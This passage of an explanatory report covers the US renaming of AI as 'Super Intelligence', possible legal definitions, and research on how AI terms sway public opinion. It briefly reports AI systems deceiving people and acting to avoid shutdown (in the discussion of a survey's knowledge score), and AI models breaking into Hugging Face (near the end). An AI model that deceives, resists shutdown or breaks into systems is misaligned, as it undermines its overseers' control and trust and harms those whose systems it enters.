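Giella credits the group, now usually called the Super Intelligence Task Force, with new guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. The announcement she links to is about a Super Intelligence task force at the Justice Department, so there may be two bodies with nearly the same name. Whichever body issued it, the guidance changed policy while the legal definition of AI stayed the same. Nothing about the guidance suggests that the new name caused this change, since a Justice Department that still said "AI" would have had the same reasons to advise companies.

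The Energy Department used the new name when it announced its awards, but the projects' titles suggest that scientists proposed many of them before September. The White House has also launched programmes to promote super intelligence, including a competition for children. These programmes fit the name's optimistic tone, but the administration already wanted more Americans to use AI.

Trump used the new name in his UN speech and rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that governments should avoid new international structures that might hold back innovation, according to Wiley. He also described American work on testing models and cybersecurity. The demand for fewer international rules follows easily from the Action Plan's goal of dominance, which was more than a year old. Someone who took "super intelligence" in its older sense might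 have concluded the opposite, as OpenAI's leaders did in 2023 when they proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence.

### What a new legal definition could change

The name would have a much larger effect if Congress wrote it into law with a new definition. Wiley lists statutes that Kratsios's proposal might affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise NIST's work on AI standards and federal AI research.

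Congress could replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and keep the definition. The laws would cover the same systems as before, including spam filters, and lawyers would mostly have to update their documents.

It could instead define Super Intelligence as only the most capable systems and use that definition throughout. This would fit the order's references to frontier systems much better, but it would narrow every law that Congress amended. NIST's authority to work on AI standards might no longer clearly cover a program that screens job applicants, and a scientist who used a small model to study crops might no longer qualify for some research funds. Critics of the Bletchley summit thought governments were neglecting present-day systems like these.

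A safer version would keep the existing definition of AI and add a second one for superintelligence, so that Congress could write rules for either. Lieu already uses the terms in much this way, and the change would remove most of the ambiguity from a bill like Sanders's. But it would defeat the purpose of Trump's order, because "artificial intelligence" would remain the legal name for the technology as a whole.

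If Congress does nothing, federal agencies will keep carrying out laws about artificial intelligence while calling it Super Intelligence in their writing. A future president could end this with another order.

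## How the terms affect public opinion

Trump dropped "artificial" partly because he thought it made the technology sound fake. A 2023 guide for people who talk to governments about AI risk says companies may have chosen "frontier" partly because it suggests discovery. Anyone who picks a term for such reasons assumes that people react to the word itself. Researchers have tested that assumption, but mostly with everyday terms such as "algorithm" and "computer program".

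### Experiments that change the name

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, without an explanation, and rated what it brought to mind. In the second, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker who was either evaluated from recordings of his calls with customers or told which machine part to check in a factory. Within each scenario, the descriptions differed only in whether a human manager or a system with one of six names did this.

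These are the average scores for three of the names:

| What people rated | "Artificial intelligence" | "Algorithm" | "Computer program" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How familiar it is (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| How far people can control it (1–5) | 3.52 | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| How human-like it is (1–5) | 2.39 | 1.97 | 1.76 |
| How capable it is (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| Fairness of evaluating Chris (1–7) | 3.00 | 3.74 | 3.15 |
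| Trust in the evaluation (1–7) | 2.48 | 3.06 | 2.66 |
| Fairness of assigning Chris work (1–7) | 5.62 | 5.73 | 5.91 |
| Trust in the assignment (1–7) | 4.94 | 4.73 | 5.28 |

People found "artificial intelligence" less familiar and more human-like than "algorithm" or "computer program", although they still rated it below the midpoint for having things like intentions and feelings. They also thought a "computer program" was easier to control than "artificial intelligence", which might affect how they think about risk. The difference in control between "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" was smaller and could be due to chance.

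When the system evaluated Chris, people rated it fairer if it was called an "algorithm" than if it was called "artificial intelligence", and fairer still if it was called a "sophisticated statistical model", which scored 4.05. No name brought it close to the 5.80 that a human manager scored. The task affected the ratings much more than the name did. The fairness score for "artificial intelligence" was 2.6 points higher when the system assigned Chris work than when it evaluated him, while the largest gap between any two names was about one point.

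Some judgments did not depend on the name. In the first experiment, people compared the system with a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and their answers were about the same for every term. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have made people think of every system as "not a human". In the second experiment, the name had no clear effect on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was consistent, unbiased and open to appeal.

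The results also provide little evidence of a name that people generally trust. "Sophisticated statistical model" scored best of the six names for evaluating Chris and worst for assigning him work.

The second experiment is better evidence about the effect of words than the first, because the system it described did the same thing whichever term was used. Computers and robots are different things, so people in the first experiment may have been rating the things rather than the words. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence* has the same problem. It studied anxiety in 552 people and found that they viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies".

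### What people count as AI

People also differ about what the terms cover. For a 2019 report, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) surveyed 2,000 Americans. It gave each of them one of four terms ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") without a definition and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that when people were asked which products use "AI", most picked virtual assistants (63%), social robots (64%) and driverless cars (56%). Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon. According to GovAI's *Additional data analysis results*, the choice of term made a clear difference to the answers for all ten products except social robots.

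Some respondents weren't paying attention. Only 68% of those given the term "robotics" picked industrial robots, so the other percentages are probably too low. Chatbots have also made AI much more familiar since the survey. Still, the survey shows that a legal definition can differ greatly from what people have in mind. The US government's current definition of "Super Intelligence" covers systems that make recommendations, but most of these respondents did not even consider Netflix's recommendations to be AI.

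GovAI also tested whether the choice of term changed people's opinions about policy. It asked some people whether AI requires "careful management", others whether robots do, and the rest about both together. On average, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the differences between the three versions were too small to distinguish from chance. People pictured different products when they heard "AI" and "robotics", but they wanted about the same amount of caution. Almost anyone could accept such a mild statement, though, and a question about a ban might have had a different result.

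### Human-like wording and warnings of danger

Critics of the AI industry often object to verbs such as "think" and "decide", which they believe make people overestimate what AI can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans. Most read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models or recommendation systems. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace workers.

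The human-like wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so, unlike an ordinary significance test, can provide evidence that an effect is absent. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

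Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Only these two of the 13 measures clearly changed. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

The evidence about society is stronger than the evidence about safety testing, because participants answered the same question about society both times. For safety testing, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, so some of the change may come from the questions. They also compared participants only with their own earlier answers, not with a similar group that had read something else.

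Both experiments suggest that content matters more than wording. Hou's participants responded more to warnings than to human-like verbs, and Langer's responded more to what the system did than to its name. Only Langer and colleagues varied the name of the technology, so the two experiments don't conflict about labels. Hou's participants also read several pages, while Langer's read a few sentences or only a term. Langer and colleagues suspect that a label matters most when people have little other information. If so, it could sway someone who sees only a headline but would matter less to a legislator who has attended several hearings.

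Many people probably have little besides the terms themselves to rely on. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the public poorly understood what AI is and how it works. The institute's researchers therefore ran a pilot survey on how people define AI before testing messages.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published experiment appears to compare "AGI", "superintelligence", "frontier AI" and "Super Intelligence" while keeping everything else the same. Many claims about how the public hears these terms therefore rest on inference, including the claims that AGI sounds like science fiction, that "frontier" sounds adventurous, and that the new federal name makes ordinary software sound impressive or menacing. These claims may well be right, since Langer and colleagues found that names can change people's impressions. But those results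 don't show which of the newer terms would reassure people and which would alarm them.

The closest available evidence is a GovAI survey that asked the same people whether they supported developing AI and whether they supported developing "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Average support for the second was 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. However, the second question was about much more capable machines, so people may have been reacting to that capability rather than to the term.

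Testing directly whether the terms affect public opinion would be fairly cheap. A pollster could give several groups the same description of a system but a different name for it, and ask whether the government should fund, test or ban it. Other groups would get only the names. If the names changed people's answers only in the groups without a description, a clear definition would be enough to remove most of the effect. The American renaming would be especially easy to test, because "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" officially have the same definition.

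### Polls on very advanced AI

Polls about very advanced AI usually define it for respondents. This makes the answers easier to interpret, but it also means people are reacting to a whole description, not just a term.

The Future of Life Institute's survey is the most detailed. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the results from 2,000 American adults, who answered between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents answered questions about "expert-level AI", defined as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.

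The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that people often call such systems "AGI" and "superintelligence", but does not explain why the survey used other terms. A likely reason is that people can understand roughly how capable an "expert-level" or "superhuman" system is, even if they have never followed the debate. Some respondents would not have known what "AGI" meant, and others would have interpreted it in different ways.

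Two later polls used other wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is about "the most powerful AI systems". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a poll by the public affairs and communications firm Bryson Gillette. That poll described superintelligent AI as better than people at almost any task, from research to persuading others.

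| Term | Respondents | Sponsor or publisher | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 17% say never develop it, and another 40% say wait until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Superhuman AI | The same 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute | 30% say never develop it, and about another 34% say wait |
| The most powerful AI systems | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 86% want a guaranteed off switch |
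| Superintelligent AI | 1,000 registered voters, late September 2026 | Bryson Gillette | 58% oppose companies building it |

Respondents were more opposed to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI, but the difference may not be due to the word "superhuman", because the survey also described superhuman AI as more capable and presented it more dramatically. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, and that many researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

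Reading arguments before a poll question does not always change people's answers much. In April 2023, pollsters asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% in the group that read no arguments, 61% in the group that read arguments for the pause, and 60% in the group that read arguments on both sides.

The answers a poll offers can affect its results more than the term it uses. In 2025, respondents could choose to delay superhuman AI until it was safe, and only 30% said that it should never exist. In 2026, 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but some of them might have accepted it with proof of safety, so the two figures don't show that opposition doubled in a year. The polls also differed in their questions, definitions and samples, so the fall from 64% to 58% doesn't show that opposition declined.

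The 2026 poll took place around the time Trump began calling all AI "Super Intelligence". Because the poll gave respondents a definition, his use of the term probably did not confuse many of them. Confusion would be a bigger problem in a poll that did not define "superintelligence".

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, released its survey results three days before it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. One of the survey's answer options, to wait until the technology is proven safe and controllable, closely resembles a condition in the statement. This doesn't make the results wrong, but some are less decisive than they look. For instance, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals. But the third most popular approach was to regulate it like software, which usually reaches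 customers without official approval. Some people evidently agreed with proposals that would be hard to combine.

The survey also found that people who knew more about AI were more cautious. Among those with high knowledge scores, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never developed, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, the score was based partly on whether people knew that AI can already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who had heard about these dangers would naturally score higher and worry more, so the result doesn't show that knowledge of AI in general makes people cautious.

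### When the public reads a term differently

The median respondent in a 2023 American survey expected AGI in two years but human-level AI in five. Experts often treat the two as nearly the same thing, but respondents did not, since they expected AGI three years earlier.

Some respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI for general use, like the chatbots they already had. "Human-level" may have sounded more demanding because it explicitly compares the machine with a person. Others may have been guessing. The median forecast for sentient AI (AI that can have feelings) was also five years, a convenient round number for anyone who is unsure. If a poll found support for "regulating AGI", lawmakers would still not know which systems people wanted to regulate.

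Defining terms in a survey helps only up to a point. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that a 2017 pilot survey defined advanced AI differently from the main survey but got similar forecasts. Respondents may have relied on the same rough idea of very advanced AI whichever definition they read. Experts may be sensitive to wording too, since AI researchers in the survey cited by RAND gave very different dates for two similar milestones.

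Even the word "AI" makes people think of different things. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* tries to explain why two large polls in 2025 seemed to disagree. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence" and found Americans almost evenly split over whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Pew found that far more Americans were concerned about AI than excited. Second Raven repeated one of the polls with 500 people, used AI to help interview them about their answers, and concluded that they had different things in mind when they judged "AI". The exercise was small, but its conclusion fits GovAI's earlier finding that people recognize some AI products as AI but not others.

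### Which risks move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and so saw a typical message about three times.

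Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children were the most consistent, since all three did well. Those about mental health varied much more, because people particularly disliked one about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Wording can therefore matter within a theme, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more.

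This method ranks messages against one another, so warnings about extinction could come last and still have an effect. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a subject, and people may not do what they tell a pollster they would do. The winning theme also showed a weakness in focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely connected the threat with politics.

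People can accept that a reason is good without acting on it, which may be why existential risk ranked low even though 66% of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI out of their top two. The poll and the message test came before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the danger may feel less remote now.

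Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already worry about and using the resulting pressure to win broader rules, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the plan could stall if politicians respond with narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

The message test compared themes, so it does not show whether campaigners should say "superintelligence", "AGI" or simply "AI". Campaigners can use the same term with several themes. Opponents of superintelligence, for example, warn about lost livelihoods as well as extinction.
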